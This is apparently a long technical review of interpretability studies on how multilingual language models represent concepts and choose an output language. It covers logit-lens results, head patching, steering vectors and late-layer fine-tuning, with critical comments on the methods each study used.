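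In an earlier task with letters, the researchers had found 32 "gaze heads" that fetch information from the relevant part of the image. To test whether these heads supply a concept or a finished word, they copied the heads' outputs between runs that differed in both image and language. Suppose the first run has a French question about a circle and the second a German question about a star. Copying the outputs from the first run into the second would produce the French "cercle" if the heads supply a finished word, or "Kreis", the German for "circle", if they supply a concept.

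They then searched for heads that change only the language and found 16 in layers 19 to 35 (counting from zero, so 35 is the last layer).

| Outputs copied into the German run | Answer, in this example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| none | Stern ("star" in German) | 100% |
| 32 gaze heads | Kreis ("circle" in German) | 82.0% |
| 16 language heads | étoile ("star" in French) | 95.3% |

The two sets of heads had separate effects, since the gaze heads never changed the language of the answer and the language heads never changed the shape. But the gaze heads are in layers 19 to 34, almost the same range as the language heads, so the model seems to collect the concept and the language over the same layers rather than in sequence.

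When Gandikota and colleagues applied the logit lens to the gaze heads' combined output, the top tokens were always English or Chinese, whatever the language of the question. The top token was the English name of the shape for all German questions and 84.2% of French questions, and the Chinese name for the remaining French questions. The combined output was nearly the same when questions about the same image were asked in two languages (a cosine of 0.95), and much less similar when the images differed but the language didn't (0.50). These heads therefore supply a concept shared by German and French questions, which the logit lens decodes as a word in one of the model's two main training languages.

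The feed-forward networks in the late layers then write the word. When the researchers copied the language heads' outputs but held the last three of these networks at their original values, the language changed in only 0.9% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues credit the last three networks with this step, but holding the five before them was almost as disruptive, with the language changing in 10.7% of cases. Holding the other attention heads in the last three layers made little difference, and the language still changed in 91.3% of cases. The process is therefore probably more than the simple addition in the invented example, and the networks seem to respond to the combination of concept and language.

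Another test bears on the lexical pivot, in which the model translates from an English word. The researchers took the vocabulary direction of a new English noun and added it to the hidden state at layer 26 while the model processed a question in German, French or Chinese. The model named that noun in the language of the question 74.6% of the time and in English only 4.6% of the time. When they added the same direction after the language heads had acted, the model gave the English word 69.2% of the time. The late layers can evidently translate something that looks like an English word. The test does not show whether these layers normally receive such an input, because the researchers inserted it.

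### How far the separation extends

In these experiments the concept came from a picture, so it had no language to begin with. When the input is "fleur", the model first has to separate the meaning from the French word, and these experiments don't test that step.

Part of the mechanism carries over to text. Gandikota and colleagues averaged the difference between the language heads' output in another language and in English, and added this average to the hidden state at layer 24. On prompts without images, this switched English answers to Chinese every time, to French 65% of the time and to German 60% of the time. But a vector they made the same way from a second task, which used drawings of objects, worked on text for Chinese but almost never for French or German.

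The second task also showed that the concept heads depend on what the model has to recognise. This task used 16 objects instead of a few shapes, and the original gaze heads transferred the object in only 9.8% of cases. A new search found 32 heads that did so in 86.1% of cases. The language heads changed less, and 10 of the 16 heads were the same in both tasks.

The result also depends on the model's size. In the 4B version, copying 16 language heads from another run changed only the language in 93.0% of cases. In the 2B version, it changed only the language in 23.7% of cases and reproduced the other run's whole word in 55.7%, so the smaller model hadn't separated the language from the concept.

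The 8B model falls back on English when it has no language signal. Switching off the 16 heads made it answer German questions in English 99.6% of the time and French ones 88.4%. It still answered every Chinese question in Chinese, because a second signal for Chinese was present in the hidden state from the early layers. When the researchers also switched off 64 other heads, 90% of the Chinese answers turned into English.

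### Finding and tuning the layers that control language

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, looked for the layers that control the output language in text models, mainly Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B. They used two measurements:

- They applied the logit lens at every layer for each token of the answer, joined the resulting tokens into words, and ran a language-identification program on the words.
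- They gave the model the same questions in English and five other languages, averaged the hidden states over each prompt, and computed the cosine similarity between the English average and each of the others.

They took language control to start at the layer where the target language first overtook English on the first measurement and the similarity in the second measurement began a lasting decline.

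In Qwen-3-32B, which has 64 layers, this happened at layer 55. Between layers 6 and 55, the English states had a similarity of about 0.99 to the French and Spanish states and just under 0.9 to the Hindi states. The languages then diverged slightly. In BLOOM, which has 30 layers, the divergence came in layers 24 to 30 and was much larger, with similarity to English falling to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi.

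Qwen often failed to complete the switch to the target language. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it answered 51.8% of questions correctly when the whole prompt was in the target language, but only 45.2% of its responses were in that language. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in the target language, accuracy rose to 60.5%, but only 8.4% of responses were in the target language. The first result is the clearer sign of a fault, because someone who writes instructions in English might reasonably expect an English answer.

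Tamo and colleagues then retrained only the last two layers of Qwen, and only the last layer of BLOOM. They used 2,000 questions on business subjects, with worked reasoning in the language of each question. For comparison, they also retrained whole models on the same data. The results for Qwen were as follows, with the share of responses in the right language first and task performance second:

| Test | Before | Last two layers | All layers |
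|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English instructions | 8.4% / 60.5% | 99.6% / 74.4% | 99.9% / 78.8% |
| Maths problems, one language throughout | 65.6% / 66.6% | 99.2% / 86.8% | 99.5% / 90.5% |
| Reading questions with wrong English answers added | 42.0% / 15.8% | 97.6% / 18.1% | 76.0% / 17.8% |

Retraining about 5% of the parameters therefore almost eliminated answers in the wrong language. The abstract slightly overstates this by giving more than 98% for both methods in every kind of prompt, which the last row contradicts. The gains in task performance may have little to do with language control, because the training examples also showed how to reason through a question. After retraining, BLOOM used the right language almost every time but still solved only 3.6% of the maths problems.

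These results are good evidence that changing the last layers is enough to control the language, but weaker evidence that the language is normally controlled there. The last layers are next to the output, so training them might correct a fault that began in earlier layers. As a control experiment, Tamo and colleagues retrained randomly chosen layers. This reduced task performance to almost nothing, but on MMLU with English instructions it still raised the share of responses in the right language to 98.3%, so the last layers aren't the only place where training can change the language.

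They also report that the middle layers kept their similarity across languages after the retraining, and present this as a test of whether the change had spread backwards. The test couldn't have failed, because a layer's hidden states depend only on the layers before it. Retraining the last two layers therefore can't alter the middle layers' hidden states on the same prompt.

### Wrong-language answers and late neurons

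Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined when an answer goes into the wrong language. They studied a version of Llama 3 8B without multilingual instruction tuning. Given questions in 15 languages, it wrote only 39.9% of its lines in the language of the question, and most of the rest were in English.

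A single token has a large effect on what follows. When the researchers replaced the first wrong-language token with the one a multilingual version of the model would have produced, the share of lines in the right language rose to 73.3%. Once an answer has begun in English, the existing English text presumably makes the model more likely to continue in English.

They used the tuned lens to compare successful and failed answers just before that token. In both groups, English tokens dominated the early and middle layers. The correct language overtook English in the last few layers of the successful answers, but English stayed ahead in the failed ones. English had to lead at the very end of the failed cases because the researchers had selected them for producing a wrong-language token, so the informative finding is that the two groups looked alike until the last few layers.

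To find what caused the failures, they scored individual *neurons*, the units of a feed-forward network. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active it is. Its importance for the wrong-language token w is

importance = log P(w, with the neuron) − log P(w, without it)

where the probabilities come from applying the unembedding at that layer. The most important neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The measure favours that result, however, because it gives little credit to an early neuron that acts through later layers.

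Switching neurons off provides better evidence. Nie and colleagues picked the 100 neurons whose importance dropped most between the original model and its multilingual version, and set their activity to zero. Across the 14 languages other than English, the share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8%. Switching off the 100 neurons that appeared most often among the important ones barely changed the share (35.8%), so the choice of neurons mattered. Performance on two general language tests fell by at most 1.5 points.

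The improvement varied a lot between languages. Arabic rose from 33.4% to 85.5%, but Korean rose only from 23.5% to 40.3%, whereas the multilingual version reached 100% in Korean. The 100 neurons are clearly not the whole cause. But removing them did help, which means that some late neurons push the answer towards English and that a missing signal for the target language can't be the only fault.

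Other researchers have looked for *language-specific neurons*, which are active mainly for one language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that place them in the later layers, while Tamo and colleagues cite one that found stronger language-specific activity in both the first and the last layers. The second pattern fits the three-stage account better, since the first layers have to assemble words from the pieces of a particular language.

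### Right answers that disappear

The last layers can also produce the right language and the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues give an example from Llama-2-7B, which they asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. It answered 多伦多 (Toronto), although the logit lens had shown "Ottawa" in English. The layers below are averages over many questions, not measurements on this one:

1. From about layer 9, the hidden state reflects the relation in the question, "capital of".
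2. From about layer 12, the answer emerges. In this case it is "Ottawa", in English.
3. From layer 28, the model changes to the language of the question. Here 多伦多 overtakes 渥太华 (Ottawa), and the model outputs it.

The failure is odd, because Toronto isn't a translation of Ottawa. Perhaps the concept still had some association with other Canadian cities, and Toronto was easier to produce. Its Chinese name begins with 多, a very common character, while Ottawa's begins with the much rarer 渥.

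Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on average across the questions that the model got right in English but wrong in another language. To test whether the last layers were to blame, they replaced them with a fixed linear map for each language:

final state ≈ W × (state at layer 30) + b

They fitted W and b on questions the model answered correctly, so the map captures the usual change into that language and leaves out anything the last layers do for a particular question. With this map, the model answered 渥太华. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%, removing about a sixth of the errors. The map starts at layer 30, two layers after the change of language begins, so it may miss mistakes made early in the change. In BLOOM-560M, a similar map raised accuracy from 43.2% to 51.7%.

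Newer models also recall facts unevenly across languages. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B with a method that rewards consistent answers across 12 languages. The training was associated with less specialisation by language inside the models, which suggests that fixing uneven recall may involve more than the last layers.

Bafna and colleagues measured how often right answers disappear in translation. They asked Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. If the logit lens showed the right meaning in any language except the source language at an earlier layer, they counted the middle stage as successful. They then computed

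share of failures due to translation = (right at an earlier layer − right at the end) / wrong at the end

If 75 of 100 words were right at an earlier layer and 35 at the end, 40 of the 65 final errors, or 62%, would be words that had been right earlier. This share was above half for 65% of the language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama-3.1, where it reached 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi. The switch to the target language usually came in the last four layers.

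The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because an intermediate answer could be right in any of about 35 languages at any of several layers, while the final answer had to be right in one language at one layer. Spanish is a particular concern because it shares some spellings with English, so a layer that merely copied the Spanish word "animal" would count as right. But Hindi shares far fewer spellings with the other languages, and translation still accounted for most of its failures in both models (59.6% and 58.2% on average).

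Some failures happen before the last layers. With Telugu as the source, Aya found the right meaning at an earlier layer only 25.3% of the time, so it mostly failed to identify the word's meaning. How well Aya identified the meaning also depended on the target language. For Spanish words, its success rate at earlier layers was 32.9 percentage points higher when the target was English than when it was Amharic.

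On four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B found the right meaning at earlier layers about as often as the 8B model but produced the right word more often. Bafna and colleagues still attribute a large share of the 70B model's failures to the last step, translating the meaning into the target language.

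## Evidence that the middle layers favour English

In most of the experiments so far, models produced only a single word or a short answer. Schut and colleagues had models write whole sentences and looked for English words in the middle layers as the models produced each word. They also steered the models with vectors from different languages, and mixed hidden states that expressed the same fact in two languages. They took all three results as evidence that models make their decisions in a space close to English. The sentence experiment shows that English words are easy to find in the middle layers, but the steering and mixing results have other possible explanations.

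### English words behind sentences in other languages

In one example, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake. The logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English words appeared for "du" ("of the") or "le" ("the").

To find out how common this is, the researchers had each of four models write 720 sentences. For every word a model wrote, they collected the tokens that the lens decoded at different layers and kept the ones found in an English dictionary. GPT-4o then picked the one closest in meaning to the model's word and graded the match from 1 to 5. If the grade was 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation), the researchers counted the word as having gone through English. In an example from GPT-4o's instructions, the closest match for the Dutch "vaas" ("vase") is "vessel", which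 gets a 3, so "vaas" doesn't count. The researchers checked 100 samples by hand.

| Model | Main training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

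On average, the models with more training languages went through English less often, but this didn't hold for every language. Aya went through English for more of its Dutch words than Llama did, even though Dutch is one of Aya's 23 languages and isn't one of Llama's eight. Schut and colleagues suggest that size also matters, with smaller models relying on English more. But Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and went through English less often on average, so size can't explain much of the variation in this table.

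The count doesn't establish that models go "through English", because a word counts if its English equivalent appears among the decoded tokens, whether or not later layers use it. Some matches may also be accidental, since the decoded lists contain many unrelated words (the one for "vaas" includes "tucker" and "art") and words on the sentence's topic could carry over from earlier tokens. Grading each word against the list for a different word in the same sentence would show how often accidental matches occur. The count also covers only English, so it can't show how often German words appear while a model is writing Dutch.

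Words spelled the same in both languages cause another problem, because "water" in the middle of a Dutch sentence could be English or Dutch. Schut and colleagues shaded the part of each bar in their charts that such words could explain. In one of their own examples, they describe "fruit" in a Dutch sentence as a noun the model selected in English, but the Dutch word is also "fruit".

The reported count of target words spelled the same as in English is 14 for Dutch, about the same for French, and zero for German. The German list contains "Bank", "Hand" and "Taxi", so the count probably missed them because German nouns are capitalised. If the charts use the same rule, the shading is too small for German. Mandarin words don't share spellings with English, yet English equivalents still appeared behind 41% to 71% of them, so shared spelling can't be the main reason for the result.

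### Content words and function words

English equivalents appeared mostly for nouns and verbs. In Aya and Llama, they were infrequent for prepositions, determiners such as "their", and some other function words. An average of about 50% can therefore hide a large difference between content words and function words. For example, if half the words in a text were content words, and 90% of those but only 15% of the function words went through English, the overall figure would be 52.5%.

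The difference between content words and function words is probably smaller in Gemma and Mixtral. If half of Gemma's words were function words, then even if every content word went through English, 40% of the function words would also have to for Gemma to reach its average of 70%. Schut and colleagues conclude that models in general process function words in the language of the prompt, which seems better supported for Aya and Llama than for Gemma and Mixtral.

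It isn't clear why function words differ. Many have no exact English equivalent. For example, "the" can be "le" or "la" in French, depending on the gender of the noun. But this can't be the whole explanation, since "and" didn't appear before the Dutch "en" in one of the examples, and the two words mean the same thing. Perhaps the model can often predict a function word from the grammar of the sentence without using a concept.

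In "Le soleil", the model had already written the masculine article "Le" by the time the lens showed "sun". The lens can't show whether the model represented a French noun before the English one appeared, or chose the article first and then a noun that fitted it.

Brinkmann, Wendler and Bartelt (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features. They found that the models often use the same features for abstract grammatical concepts across many languages. When they removed only these multilingual features, a classifier's accuracy in detecting those concepts fell to near chance across languages. They also used the features to change the models' translations in precise ways.

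This is compatible with the finding on function words, because Brinkmann and colleagues looked for grammatical properties, while Schut and colleagues looked for translations of particular words. A hidden state can represent "plural" in the same way for French and German without making the English word "the" likely.

The middle layers also contained some words in the prompt's language that were unrelated to the answer. While Llama wrote a Dutch sentence about shopping with friends, the lens showed sexually explicit Dutch words. Explicit words were more than twice as frequent in Llama for Dutch (18.35%) as for German (8.13%). Schut and colleagues point out that Llama's developers gave it safety training in German but not in Dutch. However, Llama had no safety training in Mandarin either, and the rate for Mandarin was only 7.19%.

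### Steering with English vectors

To test whether English affects what the models write, Schut and colleagues chose 72 target words, from "cat" to "thermodynamics". GPT-4o wrote ten sentences and ten prompts for each word in five languages, and native speakers reviewed and corrected them. The prompts were meant to allow several continuations. "She took a", for example, could continue with the target word "bus" or with "walk".

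The researchers used the sentences to make a topic vector for each word in each language:

topic vector = hidden state for "love" − hidden state for "hate"

For words without an obvious opposite, such as "thermodynamics", the researchers used a general set of sentences for comparison. While the model continued a prompt, they added the topic vector at strength 5 and a second vector for the required language at strength 10. They counted the steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and didn't become incoherent or repetitive.

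English topic vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. For example, English sentences about animals tended to be more useful than Dutch ones for steering a Dutch sentence towards animals. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

Some of English's advantage may come from the test itself. In Llama, the target words average 1.39 tokens in English but 2.09 in Dutch. Averaging over the tokens of a Dutch word could mix the word's full meaning with states from before the model had assembled it. The researchers also chose one strength for the topic vectors after testing on five other words. If English and Dutch vectors differ in length, the strength that suits one language may not suit the other.

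A different steering test gave English no clear advantage. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tried to make Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts more positive or more negative. Their vectors came from "Good" and "Bad", or from the corresponding words in Spanish or Chinese. These are the average sentiment scores of the continuations:

| Text | No steering | Positive, own language | Positive, English | Negative, own language | Negative, English |
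|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.161 |

Spanish vectors changed the Spanish texts more than English vectors did, both when making them more positive and when making them more negative. In Chinese, the Chinese vector for positive sentiment made the text more negative, and the English one had almost no effect. All the changes were small, and the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.022 to 0.040. Wu and colleagues describe steering across languages as consistently successful, which overstates these results. Schut and colleagues cite this study as support for their own result, but it provides little evidence that English vectors work *better*.

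### Better vectors or decisions in English

The model may select its topics in English, so that an English vector acts directly on the selection. Or English sentences may give a better estimate of a direction in a space shared across languages.

Suppose the concept is the same vector c, of length 1, in every language. Each sentence gives c plus some random noise of length s. If the noise is independent and at right angles to c, averaging n sentences gives a vector whose cosine with the concept is about

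cosine = 1 / √(1 + s²/n)

A model that has seen far more English might have less noise in English, say s = 2, compared with s = 4 in Dutch:

| Sentences per word | English vector | Dutch vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With ten sentences per word, as in the actual dataset, English vectors would work much better even though this invented model has no preference for English in its concepts. With a thousand, the advantage would nearly vanish. Repeating the experiment with more sentences per word would therefore be an easy test. If the gap stayed the same size, noise of this kind couldn't be the reason.

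A gap that remained wouldn't prove that the model decides in English, because Dutch vectors might contain a Dutch component that is the same in every sentence and so never averages out. A better test would split each vector into a part shared between languages and a part specific to its language. Schut and colleagues found that topic vectors for the same word had a cosine of about 0.8 across languages. If the shared and language-specific parts are all at right angles to one another, the shared part makes up about 80% of each vector's squared length.

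A researcher could steer Dutch text with the shared part alone. If English vectors are merely better estimates, the shared part should work at least as well as the whole English vector. If the model selects topics in English, removing the English-only part should make the steering worse, and adding that part by itself should have some effect on the topic. The French-only part would be a useful comparison, since it should have no effect on Dutch text under either explanation.

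This test has a weakness too, because the part shared by all the languages could be biased towards English. The comparison with French would still show whether English has a special role beyond that shared part. In the earlier patching control, English states gave EuroLLM no advantage over an average of other languages when the answer was in Chinese or Russian. This result fits the better-estimate explanation more easily.

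### Mixing a fact in two languages

Schut and colleagues also used questions about capital cities to study how models store facts. They began with a form of activation patching, in which they added noise to the country's name so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. The important states were in similar layers across languages. One group was at the country's name in the middle layers, and another came later, when the model recalled the capital.

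Two languages could use the same layers and still represent the fact differently, so the researchers tried mixing the states. They supposed that a state might be the sum of a fact and a language:

h(English prompt) = h(Ottawa) + h(English)

h(Dutch prompt) = h(Ottawa) + h(Dutch)

A weighted average of the two would keep the Ottawa part at full size and mix only the languages. Inserting such averages into the model usually kept its accuracy between its accuracies in the two languages. The model still gave the capital, and mainly the language of its answer changed.

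This result is consistent with English and Dutch sharing one representation of the fact, but separate representations could also survive mixing, because nothing in the mixture suggests another city. The same applies to the averaged concepts in translation. Swapping states between prompts about *different* things, as Dumas and colleagues did for translation, is a stricter test because it can show whether the language and the content change independently.

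The mixtures most often produced English answers, which Schut and colleagues take as a sign of an English-centred space. But a more confident English state would have the same effect. Suppose the English state gives "Brussels" a score of 12 and "Brussel" (the Dutch name) a score of 2, while the less confident Dutch state gives them 2 and 10. If the scores simply average, an equal mixture gives "Brussels" 7 and "Brussel" 6, and the softmax makes the English answer 73% likely. This happens even though neither state is closer to English in the middle layers than its prompt would suggest.

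The results for other languages support the same conclusion. Gemma preferred English, then German, then French, then Dutch. Mixtral also preferred English, answered in German and French about equally often, and answered in Dutch least often. Each order looks like a ranking of how readily the model writes these languages.

A mixture of a French state and a Dutch one would be more revealing, because if it often produced an English answer, the English would have to come from the model. Schut and colleagues made such mixtures, but their charts show only how often the answers were in French or Dutch.

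### English words and other kinds of input

If the middle layers use English as a common format, English might also appear there when the input isn't in a human language. Wu and colleagues tested this with arithmetic, code, images and sounds, as well as ordinary text.

When Llama-3 processed 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, the lens gave the English translation of the next Chinese token a substantially higher probability than the Chinese token itself from layer 17 to layer 31. So the pattern that Wendler and colleagues found with single-word tasks also appears in natural text.

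In a separate comparison of 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations, the hidden states of translations were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The same was true in BLOOM, where the lens showed no single language dominating the middle layers. Translations can therefore have similar hidden states even when English isn't prominent.

The hidden states for arithmetic expressions such as "5+3" resembled those for "five plus three" and, to a lesser extent, those for "two plus six", which has the same value. When the model had to supply a missing number, the English number word and the numeral had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral became more probable. English therefore didn't clearly lead in the arithmetic case, whereas it did in the Chinese text.

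The researchers then used English to change the calculation. In "4=1+3", they altered the state just before the 3 with a vector made from English sentences about "three" and "two". At the best strength, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in more than 90% of cases, producing the smaller number and then adding 1 to make the sum correct. This is better evidence than just getting the model to write "2", because the model had to use the changed number in the rest of the calculation.

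The results for code are harder to interpret. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the word "and" over the token that came next. Adding the difference between the vocabulary vectors for "start" and "end" also made the model write `range(0, end)` instead of `range(end)` in up to 67% of 159 cases. But Python's documentation uses "start" and "end" as names for these values, and programmers often use such words. A model could associate these words with the function without generally preferring English to French.

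Wu and colleagues showed the model LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black pictures. In some middle layers, the word for the colour was the closest token to the hidden state more than 20% of the time. They also showed another model, Chameleon, pictures with two colours, and replaced the hidden states for one colour with a vector for a third, made from English words. When asked which colours were in the picture, Chameleon named the new colour and the unchanged one in more than 80% of cases at the best layer. Because it still named the unchanged colour, the inserted vector hadn't taken over the whole answer.

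A similar effect appeared with sound. Researchers played animal noises to a model called SALMONN and asked whether the animal was a mammal. Adding a vector for an English word such as the name of a bird made the model less likely to answer "yes" to a mammal's noise, and the opposite change made "yes" more likely for non-mammals.

These interventions show that later layers can use information inserted in English form, even when the rest of the input is a picture or a sound. They are much weaker evidence that English is special, because the researchers tried only English words in the tests on images, sounds and code. The Spanish or Chinese word for "red" might have worked equally well. To compare languages fairly, researchers would need to insert the word for the same colour in several languages, at the same strength, and ask the question in a language other than English.

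### Where the English default lies

Circuit studies trace how particular features affect each other, so they can help locate the English preference. Lindsey and colleagues found that English was the default output of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they also swapped individual parts of the computation. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", they could replace "opposite" with "synonym", replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer. In its summary, Anthropic describes the features shared across languages as a sign of "a degree of conceptual universality".

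If the model had separate procedures for finding opposites in English, French and Chinese, it should be hard to swap their parts one at a time. The success of the swaps therefore supports the idea that the languages share concepts. But the swaps required unusually strong interventions, with features set to roughly four times their normal activity, so they show what the circuit can do under those conditions and not exactly how it works on an ordinary prompt.

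*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* also shows that intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers can change the output language. The paper treats these layers as decoding a shared form into a target language.

An English default in the outputs is different from making decisions in English. The logit lens could show English in the middle layers, as Schut and colleagues found, even if the model never formed an English word first. This would happen if a shared concept raised the scores of English words most, as in the earlier "flower" example.

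This explanation would also explain the mixed facts, where English tended to dominate when the signals for two languages conflicted. It doesn't explain the steering result by itself, because a Dutch vector should then act on the shared concept as well as an English one. Noisier Dutch vectors would explain the difference, but nobody has shown that they do in these models.

### Whether the bias reaches the answers

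Schut and colleagues write that English-centred behaviour causes models to perform worse in other languages, and they link this behaviour to cultural bias. They base both claims on other researchers' measurements of what models write, not on their own experiments.

Models can perform worse in languages other than English for several reasons. Tamo and colleagues distinguish right answers in the wrong language from wrong answers in the right language. In the first case, the model's knowledge may be sound. For wrong answers, Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, ask whether the model lacks the facts or can't access them. They point to questions requiring several facts that models answer correctly in English but not in another language, so the facts can't be missing altogether.

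*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* examines models in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. The models tended to perform best in languages whose tokens went to much the same experts as English tokens in the middle layers. One might have expected the opposite if relying on English harmed performance. But the correlation alone doesn't show that sharing experts with English helps, because more training data could both bring a language closer to English and improve performance in it.

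Ozaki and colleagues tested whether models do better when their latent language stays the same. Part of *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* compares the consistency of the latent language with how well models withstand adversarial text in questions about geography and culture. The correlations for LLM-jp-3, a model for Japanese and English, varied a great deal:

| Question language | Language of the adversarial text | Correlation |
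|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese | −0.82 |
| Japanese | English | −0.83 |
| English | English | −0.97 |
| English | Japanese | −0.17 |
| English | Chinese | −0.05 |

A lower score on their consistency measure means a steadier latent language, so the negative correlations mean that steadier models were more robust. Of the three strongest correlations, only −0.97 is statistically significant. Each comes from only five data points, and with so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 to pass the usual test.

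Even that correlation may not be causal. The five points correspond to different amounts of adversarial text. Adding more of this text could separately disrupt the answers and the latent language, which would produce a correlation even if the latent language had no influence on the answers. Testing for an influence would require changing the latent language without changing the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to such a test. When they subtracted the language-specific directions, the states moved towards English and maths scores improved slightly, so closeness to English probably isn't what holds the other languages back in maths. The errors that Wang and colleagues traced to the last layers suggest a different problem, in which the model has the right answer in a form that can be read as English but loses it while changing language.

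*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that many models that write out their reasoning didn't follow an instruction to do so in the language of the prompt. In Bengali and Yoruba, they complied less than 20% of the time. A more forceful method made them comply much more often, but could lower their accuracy. That method acts on the visible text, though, and accuracy may fall simply because a model writes worse reasoning in Yoruba than in English. The result doesn't show which language the hidden states resemble, or that good reasoning requires those states to lean toward English.

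The evidence on culture is even less direct. Schut and colleagues cite studies in which models did better on facts from Western settings, and one in which models seemed to have memorised proverbs but struggled to use them in conversation. A model could learn such a bias from the *content* of its training text. If most of the weddings described in that text are American, the model might describe an American wedding in any language, even if its concepts were neutral between languages.

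Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies on its dominant language could impose that language's way of organising things on other languages. Their example is the Danish word for 92, "tooghalvfems", which is built as 2 + (5 − 0.5) × 20. A model that converted the word to "ninety-two" internally would lose that structure, although it could still give the right number. They don't test whether this happens.

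A researcher could test for cultural bias by asking a model in Turkish to describe a typical breakfast, with and without mentioning Turkey. If Turkish food appeared only when the question named the country, the model would have the knowledge but not use it by default. To connect this to the middle layers, the researcher would have to weaken the bias toward English there, repeat the question that doesn't mention Turkey, and check whether the answer included more Turkish food.

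## How the favoured language depends on the training data

Wendler and colleagues attribute the bias towards English to the amount of English in Llama-2's training text. If they are right, a model trained on a different mixture of languages should favour a different language. Most tests of this prediction compare existing models, which differ in many ways besides their training data. A few researchers have instead trained models that differ in only one respect.

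### Models built for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-2 with eight models that specialise in a language other than English. Four are *continued* models, which are English-centred models trained further, mostly or entirely on the new language. The other four are *balanced* models, which were trained from scratch on large amounts of both English and the other language.

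| Language | Continued model | Further training (English / own language) | Balanced model | Training (English / own language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow, from Llama-2 | 10% / 90% | LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% / 48.6% |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2, from Llama-2 | 0% / 100% | Baichuan2 | not disclosed |
| French | Claire-Mistral, from Mistral | 0% / 100% | Lucie | 33.3% / 32.1% |
| Arabic | SambaLingo, from Llama-2 | 25% / 75% | Jais | 59.0% / 29.4% |

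They used the logit lens, but scored whole words instead of first tokens. For a two-token word, they read the probability of the first token at a given layer, add that token to the prompt, read the probability of the second token at the same layer, and multiply the two. This is stricter than the original score, because "f" alone no longer counts towards "flower". But it penalises words that the tokenizer splits. A word of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, scores 0.51, while a single-token word with the same probability scores 0.8.

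In the cloze task, where the whole prompt was in one of the four languages, Llama-2 showed English in its middle layers. The continued models showed their own language early on, but most still relied mainly on English. The balanced models showed mostly their own language from the early layers and very little English. The prediction therefore roughly holds.

Lucie, the balanced French model, was an exception and sometimes gave English words the higher probability. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some of their English answers were also French words with similar meanings, which makes the French results hard to interpret.

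Swallow is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because it started as Llama-2 and is the same size. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Swallow on a further 100 billion. Over both stages, Swallow's training text was still about 86% English and about 4% Japanese, yet Japanese words reached a noticeable probability in its middle layers. It isn't clear whether 4% would have been enough to produce this effect if the developers had mixed it in from the start, or whether text used later in training has more influence. The vocabulary also grew from 32,000 to 43,176 tokens, so the data weren't the only change.

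The results for Jais suggest that the favoured language doesn't have to be the one with the most training text. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, yet Zhong and colleagues count it among the models that mainly used their own language, in this case Arabic. But the Arabic evidence is weaker than the rest, because GPT-4 translated the test words and the researchers had limited means of checking the translations.

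### The languages of the prompt and the answer

Testing whether a model favours Japanese in general, rather than only when it reads and writes Japanese, requires prompts in other languages. In the 2024 version, Zhong and colleagues gave translation prompts in French and Chinese to an earlier LLM-jp model, trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. In the middle layers, Japanese was considerably more probable than English when the answer had to be in Chinese, but English was more probable when it had to be in French.

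The 2025 version varied the source and target languages separately. Japanese words became more probable in the earlier middle layers when the source language was similar to Japanese, and in the later middle layers when the target language was. In the balanced models, probability often moved from a language resembling the source to one resembling the target, and then to the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "Probabilistic Cascade". When translating the French "préparation" into Chinese (准备), LLM-jp-3 showed the Japanese 準備 in its middle layers, Llama-2 showed "prepar", the beginning of an English word, and Swallow showed both.

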